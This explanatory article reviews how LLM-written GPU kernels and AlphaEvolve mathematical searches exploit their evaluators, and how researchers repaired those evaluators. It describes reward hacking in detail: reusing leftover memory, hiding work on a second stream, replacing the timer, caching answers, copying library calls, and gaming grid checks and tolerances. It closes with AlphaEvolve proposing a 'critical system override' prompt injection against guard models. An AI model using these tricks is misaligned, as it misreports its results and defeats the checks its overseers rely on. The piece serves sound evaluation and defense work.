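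Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" (Techmeme, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, summarizing a Nikkei Asia report). The public evidence doesn't establish that the LLM planned to cheat. A kernel that failed to fill its output because of an ordinary bug would have passed the same way, and the search would have kept it for its speed. Kowatek reports that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, described the code as wrong "in [a] subtle way", which is also consistent with a bug.

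### Two warning signs and an apology

Beyer pointed out two signs that should have made Sakana suspicious. Simple CUDA code appeared to beat matrix multiplication routines that Nvidia's engineers had spent years tuning, and Sakana's two runs of the benchmark gave wildly different results. Lange and colleagues support the first point in the February paper, where they write that matrix multiplications were hard to speed up because PyTorch already uses highly optimized routines for them. Anyone can notice both signs without reading the evaluator's code, although neither reveals the cause.

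Sakana soon confirmed the exploit. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". Sakana added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had strengthened the evaluator and would revise the paper, and it apologized to readers for its oversight.

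An amended copy of the February paper credits @main_horse and says the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases". Its abstract still reports the median speedup of 1.52 times and speedups of 50 times or more. Ha estimated much smaller real gains. Techmeme quotes him as saying preliminary results put them "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times the speed of the original code.

### The revised paper

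For the revised paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran an updated search with newer LLMs. They used KernelBench's levels 1 and 2, which are its 200 single operations and short sequences. The average speedup was 3.13. After they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, it fell to 1.49. A task counted as contaminated if it met any of these criteria, which they based partly on METR's:

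- **Tiny outputs.** All output values lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that writes only zeros can pass the original tolerance.
- **Little variation.** The outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01 across different random inputs and network weights.
- **Uniformity.** The outputs are nearly the same along one of their dimensions.
- **Little effect of the input.** A new random input changes the output by less than 0.01.
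- **An inefficient reference.** Claude Sonnet 3.7, acting as an LLM judge, finds that the reference is inefficient or contains steps that don't affect the result.

The paper lists 88 contaminated tasks out of 200. About 60 of them meet only the last criterion, so the corrected average depends heavily on which code an LLM classified as inefficient. A speedup over inefficient code can also save time for anyone who runs that code, so the average's fall from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't mean that all the gains on the excluded tasks were false.

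Lange and colleagues print two kernels from contaminated tasks. One is for the diagonal-matrix task on which Ouyang and colleagues found a 13-fold speedup, and it ran 51 times as fast as the reference. The reference performs an ordinary matrix multiplication, including all the multiplications by zero. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that takes a billion multiplications. The kernel only scales the rows, which takes a million and gives the right answer for every diagonal matrix.

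But a PyTorch programmer could take the same shortcut with broadcasting, a standard feature that avoids building the full diagonal matrix. So most of the 51-fold speedup probably comes from avoiding the reference's wasted work, which doesn't require a custom kernel.

The other kernel ran 124 times as fast as its reference. The reference applies a 3D transposed convolution, averages the result over its channels and adds a constant. It then applies softmax, the function tanh and a scaling factor. The averaging leaves a single number *x* at each position, and the softmax of a single number is

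eˣ / eˣ = 1,

whatever *x* is. Every output is therefore tanh(1), or about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The kernel hardcodes the value 1.0, and a comment in its code explains why. The code still contains loops that calculate the convolution and the average, but it never uses their result. Compilers usually delete such unused calculations, which would explain how the kernel can be so fast when its code seems to do all the work.

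Both kernels exploit the task without having to return a wrong answer, so a verifier that compares outputs cannot reject them, however many inputs it tries or however small its tolerance. The benchmark's designers have to change the task or the baseline instead. By contrast, the kernel that relied on leftover memory did not compute the right answer, so a repaired evaluator can reject it.

A few extreme kernels can greatly change an average. If 3.13 is the plain average over all 200 tasks, removing just these two kernels would lower it to about 2.3, accounting for half of the total fall. The medians in the February paper were much less sensitive to extreme values. The new averages do not directly correct those medians, since they also come from a different search and fewer tasks.

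### What robust-kbench changed

The revised paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench. Its tasks come from networks that people use or train, including a small classifier of handwritten digits, ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Some tasks cover the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how each weight should change. The February system had covered only the forward pass, which produces a network's output.

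| | Original KernelBench | robust-kbench |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | five random inputs of one shape | several shapes and random seeds |
| Network weights | one initialization setting | several initialization settings |
| Tolerance | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Timing | 3 warm-up runs, then 100 timed runs | 25 warm-up runs, then 2,000 timed runs |
| Computation | forward pass | forward pass and, for some tasks, backward pass |

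The smaller tolerance catches many kernels that write only zeros. Varying the weights catches kernels that work only for one kind of initialization, and varying the shapes catches kernels that give wrong answers at other sizes. A correct kernel can still be fast only at the size the search optimized it for. Lange and colleagues tested speed on unseen shapes separately.

They also added three LLM verifiers, which read each candidate before it runs on a GPU. One checks for compilation errors, another for faulty memory access and the third for numerical errors. In each round, the search generates eight candidates and runs only the four that the verifiers rate highest. With this filter, the share of valid kernels among those tested rose from 55–70% to 80–85% in the forward tasks. On balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would score about 50%, the three verifiers were right 82%, 80% and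 73% of the time. They save GPU time, but they make too many errors to replace running the code.

Even with a better verifier, researchers still have to decide which baseline is fair. On an H100 GPU, the new kernel for layer normalization, a common step in language models, ran 12.5 times as fast as PyTorch's default mode but took more than five times as long as its compiled mode (a speedup of 0.18). A kernel for cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was slightly slower than the default mode (0.91) but 25 times as fast as the compiled mode. Of the 12 kernels in this comparison, eight clearly beat both modes, with speedups over the faster mode of about 1.1 to 3.4, far below the original headline figure.

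### The 2026 re-audit

Sakana's public archive contains 30,615 kernels from the February system. The company's evaluator had marked 17,481 of them as correct. Sakana suggested that others use the archive to train LLMs to write kernels, so any exploits in it could become training examples.

Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, reviewed part of the archive to compare it with their own system at Nvidia. They chose 59 KernelBench problems, mostly operations that matter for current language models, and had already left out two with known shortcuts. For each problem, they took the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct and had an LLM judge compare its code with the reference. The judge gave it one of four labels:

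- **No issue.** The kernel does the intended work.
- **Minor issue.** The kernel does essentially the intended work but has a small flaw that probably doesn't affect its speed. For example, it may fail on data with a different layout in memory.
- **Gaming.** The kernel skips or fakes part of the work.
- **PyTorch-only.** The code just calls PyTorch's existing operations, as most of the first ResNet-18 translation did.

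They accepted kernels with either of the first two labels. If the judge gave a kernel any other label, they moved on to the next-fastest one, until they found an acceptable kernel or ran out.

The judge reviewed 450 kernels. It accepted one for each of 52 problems, 28 without issues and 24 with minor ones. For five problems it rejected every kernel, and for the remaining two the archive had no kernel marked as correct. The accepted kernels were typically about 13% faster than PyTorch, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.13. In a geometric mean, a speedup of 2 and one of 0.5 average out to 1.

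The review of each problem stopped at the first accepted kernel, so about 398 of the 450 kernels reviewed (88%) must have been rejected. This rate is not an estimate for the whole archive, because the review started with the fastest kernels, where exploits are most likely. The five problems without an acceptable kernel could also account for around 350 of the rejections, since the archive has about 70 supposedly correct kernels per task on average. Some rejected kernels were PyTorch-only, and these may give correct answers even though they contain no new kernel.

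The figure of 1.13 is also uncertain. Hari and colleagues used the speedups that Sakana had reported and did not run the kernels themselves. An LLM judge that reads code can detect a missing convolution, but it cannot correct a faulty time measurement. It may also reject a legitimate kernel or accept an exploit. Rerunning the 52 accepted kernels, with the candidate first and the memory overwritten beforehand, would test both their outputs and their speed.

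## How can a GPU kernel score well without doing the work?

An evaluator for GPU kernels compares a candidate's output with the reference, measures its running time and assumes that it contains a new kernel. One of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels passed the output comparison by reusing an answer left in memory. Other kernels compute the right answer but prevent the timer from measuring most of their running time. Others call the library routine they were supposed to replace, so their output and measured time are both genuine.

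### Wrong outputs that pass

PyTorch's standard comparison accepts an output *y* if its distance from the reference value *r* satisfies

|y − r| ≤ a + b|r|,

where *a* is the absolute tolerance and *b* the relative tolerance. Suppose that both are 0.01 and the correct outputs are 0.0048, 0.0051 and 0.0053. A kernel that returns three zeros misses by at most 0.0053. The limit is slightly above 0.01, so the kernel passes with an error of 100%. If the correct outputs were 4.8, 5.1 and 5.3, the limit would be about 0.06 and the zeros would fail. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is therefore safe only when outputs are much larger than 0.01. Dropping the absolute part isn't a solution, because correct kernels would then fail wherever the true value is zero or very close to it.

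An evaluator can instead fit the tolerance to each task. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, ran each reference program repeatedly on random inputs to find the absolute tolerance it needed, then added a margin of 25%. Its evaluator also rejects an output of all zeros when the reference output is not all zeros.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), from a startup that works on LLM-written kernels, describes a kernel that returned garbage and had a reported speedup of 104.89. The task ended with a softmax over 16,384 classes, so a typical correct output was 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. The tolerance of 0.001 was 16 times as large, so a wrong output could still pass. The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip offers and ended up working with whatever numbers happened to be there. It finished in 0.020 milliseconds, far too little time for the 34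 billion multiplications the task requires.

Wafer's engineers noticed the implausible speed, but the kernel passed their existing checks a second time. They then added a test that runs a kernel several times on the same input and requires bitwise identical outputs. Leftover numbers change between runs, so this kernel fails. A kernel that writes only zeros would still pass. The test can also reject correct kernels whose threads add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

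Random inputs can miss an exploit if they all have something in common. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tested it on numbers between 0 and 1, for which ReLU changes nothing. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it measures 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test. The reported speedup was 374-fold. For any other size, it computes ReLU correctly, so testing at several sizes, as robust-kbench does, would not expose the exploit.

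Zhang and colleagues keep the input size fixed and run each kernel on the original values, the same values multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and their negatives. The negative inputs expose the ReLU kernel. The rescaled inputs also reveal unintentional mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on the tripled ones.

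Some wrong kernels pass all four tests. One task combines each prediction in a 32,768 by 32,768 table with its column's target (+1 or −1), then averages the results. A kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 used the row's target instead and had a speedup of 8.3. Because the predictions and targets are random and independent, the two averages are almost equal, and rescaling or negating the inputs doesn't change that. Inputs in which the predictions are correlated with the targets would reveal the error. For example, if the left half of the table held predictions of 0.2 with targets of −1, and the right half held predictions of 0.8 with targets of +1, the correct average would be 0.7 and the kernel's would be 1.0.

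A kernel can also store a correct answer and return it later. Evaluators usually check the output in one run and measure the time in others, assuming that every run does the same work. Lin and colleagues saw agents compute a result during the check, store it under the input's memory address and return a copy in the timed runs. In *CUDA-L1*, whose reinforcement learning used KernelBench tasks, some kernels returned an old result for a new input at the same address. In a few cases the old and new answers differed by less than the tolerance.

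To prevent this, Lin and colleagues' evaluator copies the input to a new address, 256 bytes further on, before each timed run. A kernel could still identify the input by its values. It would be safer to use new random values in every timed run and check the outputs afterward.

### Running time that the timer misses

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and several streams can run at once. KernelBench's original timer recorded the start and end on the main stream only, so it assumed that a candidate would do all its work there. Suppose that the reference and a candidate both need about 9 milliseconds, but the candidate sends its work to a second stream:

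| Time | Main stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 ms | The timer starts | Empty |
| 0.1 ms | The candidate hands over its work | The computation begins |
| 0.5 ms | The candidate returns and the timer stops | The computation continues |
| 9.1 ms | Empty | The computation ends |
| 9.2 ms | The evaluator reads the output | Empty |

The timer shows 0.5 milliseconds, for an apparent speedup of 9/0.5 = 18, but the candidate is actually slightly slower than the reference. The evaluator mistakenly records the end time before waiting for the entire GPU to finish. The output is still correct because the evaluator reads it after that wait.

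This exploit produced an apparent 18-fold overall speedup early in the training of *CUDA-L1*. Of the 250 programs the model wrote for KernelBench, 82 (32.8%) used it. The researchers concluded that prompt instructions would not be enough and changed the timer so that the clock stops only after the main stream has waited for every stream the candidate created. The final model had an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

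The researchers had also guarded carefully against random timing errors. They measured each candidate for 30 minutes, alternated it with the reference in random order and repeated any measurement above 3 on another GPU. These steps would not catch the stream exploit, because the timer misses the second stream in every run and on every GPU.

*CUDA-L1* describes further safeguards during training. When the reward jumps, a second model inspects the code, with the three most similar known exploits in its prompt. The training also limits each reward to within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. If the mean speedup is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.4, every speedup of 2 or more earns the same reward. A false speedup of 18 therefore earns no more than a real speedup of 2, but it still earns the maximum reward, so the model can still learn the exploit.

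METR removed 17 solutions that used streams from its 2025 kernel study because it could not time them reliably. Lin and colleagues forbid multiple streams. They acknowledge that legitimate kernels then can't always reproduce what PyTorch's compiler does, but consider this acceptable because large kernels for language models gain little from extra streams.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids the problem by timing a complete AI framework from a separate process, so the measurement includes work on any stream, thread or process. However, one kernel has only a small effect on the total time. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the running time, making it twice as fast shortens the whole run by 2.5%.

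A candidate can also delay its work until the timer has stopped. *CUDA-L1* describes a case that GitHub users found, in which a program was supposed to multiply two matrices. It returned an object that looked like a result but contained only the matrices and instructions for multiplying them. The multiplication ran only when the evaluator compared the object with the reference output. The evaluator had accepted any returned object as a finished result. Before the timer stops, it now requires an ordinary PyTorch tensor, the standard container for numbers, on the right device and with its own memory.

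Lin and colleagues describe another case, in which the timed runs did no work. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that a program can replay them with little overhead. PyTorch made the recording on a separate stream, but the candidate's kernel wasn't given that stream and ran on a different one. It therefore computed the right output once, during the recording, and passed the check. The recording was empty, so replaying it took almost no time. A programmer could easily make this mistake without meaning to cheat. Clearing the output memory before each replay and checking it afterward would expose the problem, whether or not it was deliberate.

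Some candidates tamper with the timer. Python lets a program replace functions while it is running, and the evaluator and the candidate often share one Python process, so a candidate can swap the function that reports elapsed time for one that always returns a small number. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues also found timer manipulation in live kernel competitions, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*. Lin and colleagues detect replacements by comparing the memory addresses of critical timing functions before and after the candidate runs. Running the timer in a separate process, as *RealisticTritonBench* does, is a stronger defense because the candidate can't access the timing functions.

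Even when the timing is accurate, a speedup can be false if the generated program solves a different problem from the reference. Some *CUDA-L1* programs reduced the batch size or other dimensions set by the task, so they had less to compute than the reference. The researchers told the model in its prompt not to change these settings. An evaluator that supplies the sizes itself and checks the output's shape doesn't need to rely on the model following that instruction.

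### Calling the library instead of replacing it

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. They distinguish six types of program that avoid the intended work:

| Type | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own version of the operation |
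| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimization | Contains a custom kernel, but a condition always selects PyTorch instead |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it |

As in the training of Kevin, copying PyTorch is a safe way to earn a reward. An incorrect program earns 0, and a correct one earns

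σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A program that only matches the baseline's speed gets a reward of σ(0.2), or 0.55, while one that is twice as fast gets σ(1.2), or 0.77. Copying the baseline therefore gets about 70% of the reward for a twofold speedup.

Tehrani and colleagues screened the programs in two steps. Software first listed every custom kernel in the code. It then started at the program's entry point and followed each name to its definition, and the names in that definition to theirs, until it found nothing new. If it reached no custom kernel, the reward was 0. GPT-5 judged the programs that passed, using a prompt that described the known types of exploit and included an "unknown" category for new ones.

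The search for names catches a forgotten kernel or a program with no custom kernel. It can't catch the identity, no-op and unused-output types, because these do run a kernel. It should also miss ghost optimizations, since the kernel's name appears on a line the program never reaches. Catching these four types therefore depends on the judge. Recording which kernels the GPU launches would catch ghost optimizations without a judge, but it wouldn't show whether a kernel did anything useful.

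A program may also replace only the easy part of a task, as Baronio and colleagues' model did before they banned PyTorch's ready-made operations. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) uses the term "lazy optimization" for correct but trivial kernels that bring no meaningful speedup. But banning all library routines also rules out useful work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 left a matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library and fused the four steps after it into one new kernel. The program ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch with 16-bit numbers. A user who wants fast code would accept it, but a benchmark of kernel writing might count only the fused part.

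### Which shortcuts are legitimate?

Researchers disagree most often about numerical precision. A GPU can multiply 16-bit numbers (FP16) much faster than 32-bit ones (FP32), but FP16 keeps only about three significant digits, while FP32 keeps about seven. For example, FP16 rounds 1.0004 to 1. That error passes when both tolerances are 10⁻³ and fails when both are 10⁻⁴. Lin and colleagues treat a hidden switch from FP32 to FP16 as an exploit, and it was the most common exploit among the 14.5% of submissions they flagged. However, they permit lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance.

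If lower precision is acceptable, the baseline should be allowed to use it too. *KernelOPT* (2026) reports a matrix multiplication 2.89 times as fast as the baseline, but the kernel converts its inputs to FP16. Only a comparison at equal precision could show how much of the gain came from better code. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison using TF32, which multiplies FP32 matrices faster but slightly less precisely. PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting. On KernelBench's short sequences of operations, letting the baseline use TF32 reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

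A stricter tolerance keeps out some low-precision kernels, but it also rejects correct ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a correct FP32 kernel that adds up a million numbers in several stages can differ from the reference by 6 × 10⁻⁴. When they tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the stricter test removed mainly tasks with long sums, where the kernels tended to be slow.

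How much error is acceptable also depends on where the kernel will run. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, took 1,160 published kernels that had passed the usual tolerance test and swapped them into 13 working AI models. In 55% of 2,739 replacements, at least one of the model's final answers changed. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original in 94.7% of cases, and most small changes affected answers on which the model had been nearly undecided. But in 11 cases accuracy dropped by more than 50 points. The language model Gemma-4-E4B fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on a multiple-choice test.

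The worst failures produce infinite or undefined scores, unlike ordinary rounding. Wang and colleagues tried three kernels for the last layer of the same Gemma model in FP16, all of which had passed the same test. One left the model's accuracy unchanged, and the other two each reduced it by 59.5 points, with such scores on 840 of 1,000 questions. In a separate experiment, they added random errors of up to 0.01 to a larger Gemma model. The errors changed 73.6% of its answers when added to one normalization step and none when added to the last layer. A single tolerance is therefore unlikely to suit every operation, although Wang and colleagues did not test other tolerances.

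Researchers also disagree about algebraic shortcuts. *CUDA-L1* presents a 64-fold speedup on KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task as a successful optimization, whereas Lange and colleagues excluded that task as contaminated. Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks whose correct output is always zero. One of them takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the mean of that result, which is the same number. GPT-5.5 recognized the pattern in all three tasks and returned zeros, for speedups of 34-fold to 235-fold. Zhang and colleagues kept three other tasks that algebra made more than ten times as fast, because their output still depended on the input.

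That rule makes sense for a kernel-writing benchmark, since returning zeros takes no GPU programming skill. But redundant operations also occur in real programs, so the Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some in its revised KernelBench.

Zhang and colleagues even classify one kernel as a hack although it is correct for all finite inputs. It must compute a running product along rows of 32,768 numbers. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for FP32 and rounds to zero within about 150 steps. The kernel then stops multiplying and fills the rest of the row with zeros, which made it 4.3 times as fast as the baseline. Since zero times any finite number is zero, the output is wrong only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. One of the two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still wrote that the kernel would fail on general inputs, such as numbers of 1 or more. The kernel's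 real weakness is that its speedup would disappear with inputs close to 1, because the product would take far longer to reach zero.

Evaluators also disagree about whether specializing a kernel to one input shape is a hack. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for a network with 64 channels and hard-coded that number into its main loop. This let the compiler lay out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as the baseline. Both LLM judges flagged it as a hack because it ignores any channels beyond the 64th. Zhang and colleagues overruled them after reading the code, because kernel programmers routinely specialize in this way. Unlike the ReLU shortcut, which also checks for a particular size, this kernel is designed to work for any input values of the size it expects.

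Whether that is enough depends on the specification. METR notes that fixed shapes represent some real uses but not all, and most *SOL-ExecBench* problems come with about 16 different sizes. A specialized kernel is much safer if it stops with an error when it receives the wrong size, but GPT-5.5's kernel would silently return a wrong result.

Strict rules can also penalize ordinary code. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant in a kernel challenge run by METR reports adding a standard Triton setting for hiding memory delays. The program passed the correctness tests, and Claude's written review called it legitimate, but the system still labeled it reward hacking and barred it from the leaderboard. The setting had not made the program faster. This is one person's account and the cause may have been a simple bug, but in a search or a training run the same error would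 teach the model to avoid a legitimate technique.

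## How do searches for mathematical objects and algorithms exploit their evaluators?

An evaluator for mathematical objects has to turn a mathematical condition into a calculation that finishes quickly, and that calculation may accept objects that break the condition. A search can exploit this gap, though it usually has no timer to manipulate or library routine to copy. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. Their examples include conditions that the evaluator checked only at selected points and cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

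### Conditions checked at finitely many points

Suppose that a function f must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1. A computer can't try every x, so the evaluator calculates f at grid points a distance h apart and accepts the function if all the values are positive. The following function passes for any positive d:

f(x) = d − A sin²(πx/h).

At each grid point, x is a whole multiple of h, so the sine is zero and f equals d. Halfway between adjacent grid points, f equals d − A, which is negative if A exceeds d. With d = 0.01 and A = 5, the evaluator computes 0.01 at every grid point, but the function falls to −4.99 between them.

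A grid with twice as many points rejects this function but accepts the same formula with h/2 in place of h. A limit on the slope fixes this. If f changes by at most L per unit of x, it can fall by at most Lh/2 between a grid point and the nearest midpoint, so it is positive everywhere if every grid value exceeds Lh/2. In the example, the steepest slope is πA/h, so the grid values, which all equal d, would have to exceed πA/2. The function therefore fails whenever A exceeds d. This stricter test also rejects some functions that are positive everywhere. With A = 0.8d, the function never falls below 0.2d, but it fails because πA/2 is about 1.26d.

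Georgiev and colleagues encountered this kind of leak in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. The evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at selected points. The LLM could propose any function, and the search always ended with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. Such scores are easy to recognize because mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411.

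If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The evaluator can compute the integral of a step function exactly, as a simple sum. The ratio also involves the overlap between the function and a shifted copy of itself, which must be large for every shift. For step functions, this overlap is linear between consecutive multiples of the step width, so its minimum occurs at a multiple and the evaluator needs to check only finitely many shifts. The same restriction had led to improved bounds on several related problems.

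In another problem, the evaluator's inferences from correct points were false. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined in pairs by edges. The task was to find the smallest share of possible triangles a graph can contain for each share of possible edges. Each candidate returned 100 lists of numbers. The evaluator turned each list into a graph, plotted its two shares as a point, joined the 100 points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better.

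A graph with half of all possible edges can avoid triangles entirely. With two thirds of the edges, at least 2/9 (about 0.222) of all possible triangles must be present. A straight line between these two points gives 0.133 at 60% of the edges, but the true minimum is about 0.142 because the curve bulges upward between the points. The search chose its points to cut off these bulges, and so achieved a smaller area than is mathematically possible.

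The repair used the known fact that, as the share of edges grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls and rises at most three times as fast. The evaluator now draws a level line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and scores the candidate only on the bounds these lines give. In the example, it would use a triangle share of 0.222 at 60% edges until the candidate supplied a graph with an edge share closer to 60%. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

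Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because the optimal curve was already known, a check that isn't available for an open problem. They had told the LLM only to produce 100 lists of numbers, not what the problem was, so the exploit didn't require any knowledge that straight lines were unjustified.

A conflict between score and theory can also mean that the theory is wrong. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's best results fell short of the answer the researchers had expected. The researchers then realized they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities the search had suggested.

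Checking only selected points is harmless when a single point is enough to answer the question. To refute one conjecture about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues needed a point in a certain region that was more than 1 unit from every critical point. Their evaluator checked only some points in the region, so it could miss a counterexample, but it couldn't produce a false one except through rounding errors.

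They took more care when a condition had to hold everywhere. For polynomials whose size should vary little around a circle, they measured the size at a limited number of points during the search and checked the final results at more points. They also worked on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits through a corridor with turns. An evaluator that checks separate positions can miss a collision between them, so they used very small movements and counted only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84 for the same object. Both exceed 1.77, the estimated volume of the better of two earlier designs.

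### Shapes that are almost forbidden

Rounding errors matter most for objects that come close to breaking a rule. Georgiev and colleagues built protection against such objects into several scores.

One problem asks how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two of them touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the score added up the squared deviations from 2. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them, which is close to zero when the lines are nearly parallel. If the sine is 10⁻¹², a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 10⁻⁴. To keep the search from using nearly parallel cylinders, the evaluator required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. For seven cylinders, which other mathematicians had already proved possible, the search reached a total deviation of about 10⁻²³. For eight, it got no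 lower than 0.003.

Another problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from at least four others. A search can nearly achieve this by bunching corners together. Suppose four corners lie almost in a line, a distance s apart, and a fifth faces them from a distance of 1. The distances from the fifth corner to the other four differ by only about s², which is one millionth if s is 0.001. The evaluator therefore divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so bunching the corners more tightly no longer helped. The search found polygons in which every corner is equally far from three others, but none in which every corner is equally far from four.

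A third search tried to place as many points as possible without any *k* of them forming a convex polygon, and its score penalized points that lie almost in a straight line. When three points are almost in line, a rounding error can decide whether a corner bends inward or outward. The evaluator therefore rejected any arrangement with two points too close together or three points that formed too small a triangle. For every *k* up to 8, the search found 2ᵏ⁻² points with no such polygon, which matches the known record. With one more point, its best arrangement always contained a single such polygon. At *k* = 8, with 65 points, a misjudged corner could have hidden that polygon and produced a false record.

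### How a tolerance can decide a record

In a popular test problem for these systems, the program places 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1. The circles must not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. If a verifier lets two circles overlap by a small amount *e* and lets a circle cross the edge of the square by *e*/2, a program can take a valid packing and enlarge every radius by *e*/2. Touching circles then overlap by *e*, which the verifier accepts, and the sum grows by 26 × *e*/2 = 13*e*. A tolerance of one millionth adds 0.000013 to the score.

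That is enough to matter, because recent records for this problem differ only in late decimal places. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's first published packings, with rounded values, improved the third decimal. Other groups then refined them, and a short new run of AlphaEvolve beat the refined versions. They think further gains depend mostly on computing time. Results this close can be compared only if the verifiers use the same tolerance, or none.

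*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used a verifier that shares no code with the evolved programs, allows no overlap and shrinks the circles slightly to remove rounding effects. On packings of 26 and 32 circles, the search matched the records or came within one millionth of them, but did not beat them. With 26 circles, allowing an overlap of one ten-millionth would have added 1.3 millionths to the score, enough to turn a shortfall of one millionth into an apparent record.

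The same search beat ten records for packings of 101 to 114 circles by 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania, the public database of such packings, accepted the results. These gains are too large to be explained by a tolerance for overlapping circles. For 101 circles, the sum of the radii rose by 0.125, which would require allowing circles to overlap by about 0.0025, or roughly 5% of an average radius.

However, Sander's simple starting program had already beaten all ten records before the LLM changed it. The paper's totals imply that the starting program accounts for about three quarters of the final gain over the old records. A strict verifier confirms that the packings are valid, but the old records were a weak baseline for measuring what the LLM contributed.

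### Tricking a language model inside the evaluator

In two experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs call language models themselves. The first was a guessing game in which each program had to identify a series of hidden functions, from simple straight lines to extremely complicated formulas. A correct guess earned 1,000 units, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. To gather information, a program could do three things:

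- **Evaluate the function.** Its value at any point cost 1 unit.
- **Ask the oracle.** A simple question to an LLM that knew the function cost 10 units.
- **Ask a helper.** Any question to an LLM that did not know the function also cost 10 units, and the program could run any code that the helper wrote.

At first the game worked as intended. Programs queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. They then sent the helper the answers and the function's values at ten points, and the helper wrote code to search for the exact formula.

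To guard against lucky guesses and programs that could handle only one kind of function, the researchers tested each program on about 100 functions. This took hundreds of oracle calls per program, so they could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. They instructed it never to reveal the function, but some wordings of a question sometimes led it to give the formula away in its answer. Asked whether the function was periodic, for example, it might restate the question and name the function as 1/(x+6). A 10-unit question had then produced an answer worth 1,000 units. Soon the best programs competed only on how quickly they could get the oracle to reveal the function.

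The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and counted any other reply as "yes". One answer can at most halve the number of possible functions, so a single reply could no longer contain the formula. But the cheap model was often wrong, especially about complicated functions or questions, and the helper didn't always write good code. The evolved programs still beat programs without access to LLMs, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

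The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. An angel always tells the truth, a devil always lies, and a gatekeeper tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Cheap LLMs played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

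The search soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83 on average, because the models mishandled questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether this is true, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's LLM then proposed prompt injection, which means inserting text that overrides another model's instructions, and described this as an attack on "the framework of the simulation itself". The final question, which declared a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, earned the full $110.

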